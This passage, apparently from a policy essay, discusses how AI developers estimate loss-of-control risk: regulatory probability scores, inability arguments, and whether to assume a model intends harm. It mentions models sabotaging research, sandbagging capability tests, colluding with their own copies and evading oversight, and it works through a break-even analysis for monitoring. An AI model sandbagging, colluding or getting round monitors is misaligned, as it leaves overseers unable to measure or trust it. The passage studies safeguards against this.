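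Such reviews can catch a company that leaves out awkward evidence or reasons badly, but they can't show whether "very low" is well calibrated, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about a small probability. Reviewers also can't easily find routes to harm that nobody has listed. Anthropic's February 2026 report analyses at least eight routes, including sabotage of research at other AI companies and of decisions in major governments, and then has a section on "other pathways". The August report openly makes the adequacy of its list a separate claim, that "threat modeling is sufficient", on which every other claim depends.

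### Probability estimates under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their most capable models, including the risk of losing control over a model. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers the Code. In May 2026, OpenAI published a similar one, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It applies the assessment to released models and, in some cases, to models OpenAI uses only internally, if the danger is that they might get round oversight.

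The Code allows a developer to give a score in words, as a position in a table of likelihood and severity, or as a range of percentages. A score of "very low" would probably meet the formal requirement, but it would be of little use to a regulator.

An inability argument fits the Code better than it may seem to, because a developer who can show that P(S|I) is below 1 in 1,000 has set an upper limit on the probability of harm without estimating intent. A developer who can't show this has to put a probability on intent or leave it implicit. It would help regulators to see the judgements of intent and ability separately, because incidents like those of July 2026 might change one estimate but not the other, and regulators couldn't tell which had changed from a single word.

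### Whether assuming intent goes too far

A developer who assumes a capable model has bad intent has to distrust everything it produces. If a company uses the model to write most of its code and do much of its safety research, someone else has to check all of that work, which takes more effort as the model improves. A person who thinks scheming is very unlikely will see this as a lot of work to guard against a threat that probably doesn't exist.

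It is also unclear where the assumption should stop. Someone who assumes that a model wants to deceive can also assume that it hides its abilities, cooperates with its copies and has inherited safeguards that an earlier model sabotaged. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind's case for not proving that the model had not sandbagged. They also doubt that behavioural tests alone could ever justify a high-stakes decision. Perhaps no behavioural test could prove that a model had not sandbagged, and if so, no model would meet their standard.

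The usual reply is that testers assume only the model's intent, and base their estimate of its capabilities on evidence. A nuclear regulator who assumes determined attackers still limits the weapons it assumes they have. Testers can likewise assume that a model would cooperate with its copies, then measure how well it does so. They can also restrict the assumption to uses where a betrayal would matter most. Google's framework does this by requiring safeguards for "high-risk" internal uses rather than every use.

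This reply is sound but incomplete. If the AI system may be sandbagging, measurements of its ability are also in doubt, so they can't settle how much protection is enough. The developer needs another way to decide, and break-even analysis, which Mueller and Stewart applied to counterterrorism, provides one.

Suppose a model that intends harm has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion loss in a year, and a monitoring system that costs $50 million a year would cut this to 1 per cent. The system would save an expected $4 billion (4 per cent of $100 billion) if the model intends harm, and nothing if it does not. It is worth buying if the probability of intent is above $50 million ÷ $4 billion, or 1.25 per cent. A second system at the same price that reduced the chance of the loss from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would save an expected $100 million if the model intends harm, so it would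 be worth buying only if the probability of intent were above 50 per cent.

Carlsmith would buy the first system and reject the second, as would anyone whose estimate lies between 1.25 and 50 per cent. A convinced sceptic would reject both. Assuming intent is therefore useful for designing and testing safeguards, but deciding when to stop adding them still depends on a probability, though a very rough one is often enough.
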